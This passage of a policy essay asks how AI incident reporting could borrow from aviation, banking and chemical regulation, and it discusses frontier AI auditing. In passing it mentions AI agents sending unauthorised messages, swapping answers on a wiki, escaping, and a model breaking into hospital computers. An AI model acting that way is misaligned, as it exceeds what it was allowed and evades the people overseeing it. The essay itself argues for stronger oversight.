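- she must not have broken the rule deliberately;
- the event must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she must file the report within ten days of the event, or of learning that she had broken a rule.

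These limits address the common worry that immunity lets the guilty escape. Immunity protects someone who made an honest mistake and reported it quickly. A pilot who flies drunk gets no protection by filing a report, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities.

Nobody can say how many crashes the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons at once. The reports also can't show how often an error happens, because pilots choose whether to file, and some do so mainly for the protection.

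Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine dangerous industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that few systems are designed both to learn from incidents and to punish people for them, because the two aims call for opposite features. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government may need separate systems for AI, one for learning and another for holding companies to account.

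They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for flight attendants, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others. A study of aircraft collisions with birds and other animals estimated that 91% reached the FAA's database, through one main system and at least ten smaller ones. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed. An AI scheme could likewise collect reports from a company's engineers, its customers, outside testers and the owners of websites where agents appear.

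The aviation reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. A report without a name is fairly anonymous among many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone who read a report about agents swapping answers on an old German wiki would soon guess which company was involved. An engineer's report might also describe an unreleased model, whereas a pilot's rarely exposes anything her airline sells. Pilots also have an unusually good reason to want the system to work, because their own safety depends on it.

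Even so, a neutral body that collects reports from AI company staff seems worth trying. Wei and Heim mention bills in Congress that would have set up or explored voluntary reporting at NIST, which writes standards and, like NASA, doesn't punish anyone. In May 2026, one OpenAI team noticed the agents' unauthorised messages, but nobody escalated the warning. An engineer might have reported the messages if there had been a safe place to do so.

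### Too many reports and too few people to read them

Reporting duties have other costs besides discouraging tests.

| Cost | Possible remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Too many reports | Immediate reports of serious events, regular totals for the rest | A minor event may be an early warning |
| Leaks of dangerous detail | Officials or auditors read the details at the company | Officials have no copy to consult later |
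| Loss of trade secrets | A full copy for the agency and an edited one for the public | Companies may mark too much as secret |
| Agencies that can't use what they receive | Expert staff, outside auditors and legal power to act | All of these cost money, and new powers need legislation |

A company that faces a fine for reporting too little and none for reporting too much will report everything. Banks, for example, have to report suspicious payments. The economist Előd Takáts argued that as fines rise, banks report more harmless payments, until investigators can't find the criminal ones. He suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report.

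AI companies are already looking into tens of thousands of incidents, so a reporting duty could flood officials in the same way. If an official spent two hours on each of 20,000 reports, the work would take about 22 people a full year. Wei and Heim discuss making reports compulsory above a threshold, with voluntary channels for everything else. For AI, I would add a regular count of the smaller incidents and the number of runs they came from. Officials could then see whether agents were escaping more often, without reading about every attempt.

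Leaks are more serious for AI than for most products, because a report on how a model broke into a hospital's computers is also a set of instructions for doing it. Government agencies get hacked too, so the simplest protection is for the agency not to hold those instructions. The company can report what happened and how bad it was, and the agency can send someone to read the technical record on the company's premises.

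The chemical law has a workable procedure for trade secrets. Under the 1991 programme, a company that wanted to keep information confidential had to mark the exact words, justify the claim in writing, and supply a second copy for the public with those words removed. If it made no claim when it sent the study, it could not make one later. If it kept the name of the chemical secret, it had to give a general name instead. An edited study can be of limited use to someone living near the factory who wants to know what is in the water. But officials had the whole document, and they had the company's written reasons even when it withheld too much.

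Even with the studies, the EPA found it hard to restrict chemicals. In 1994 GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported that the legal standards for restricting a chemical were so high that they had usually discouraged the agency from trying. The EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to deal with the danger. Congress removed that requirement in 2016.

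The EPA was also slow to obtain and review new evidence. It could order manufacturers to test chemicals, but by June 1991 it had received all the data it required for only 22 chemicals and had finished reviewing 16 of those, according to an earlier GAO report. By 1994, its inventory listed about 72,000 chemicals.

The EPA received mandatory reports for decades but could rarely do much with what it learned, which is the best argument against assuming that information leads to action. A legislature that requires reports from AI companies should decide at the same time who will read them, what that office may do when a report reveals a problem, and how soon it should act.

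### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Outside auditors could supply some of the expertise that agencies lack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors with deep access to confidential information check AI companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would also judge each company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

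The audits would examine the whole company, including its internal deployments, its protection against theft and how its managers make safety decisions. An audit of a single released model would miss all of these and quickly go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, and a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting company secrets by controlling how auditors see them. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for them. The public would get an edited report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and to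 firms that may want to buy them.

The proposal could also reduce the incentive not to test, because auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones the company had picked. An auditor might ask for an awkward test that the developer had avoided. This depends on audits being hard to refuse, because a company that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary audit for the same reason that it skipped the test. Brundage and colleagues hope that government purchasing rules and insurers will push companies to accept audits.

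Auditors have a reason to go easy on a company that pays them. The proposal would have auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and make staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board Congress created to oversee accountants after the Enron scandal. Even that board hasn't ended bad audits, and accountants have had much longer than AI auditors to agree on what makes a good audit.

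Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The first matches the best current work by outside assessors and relies heavily on what the company tells them. They want every frontier developer to reach it now, and the most advanced developers to soon reach the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Until they are, a regulator still has reason to want reports from the company's own staff, even when an audit finds no problems.
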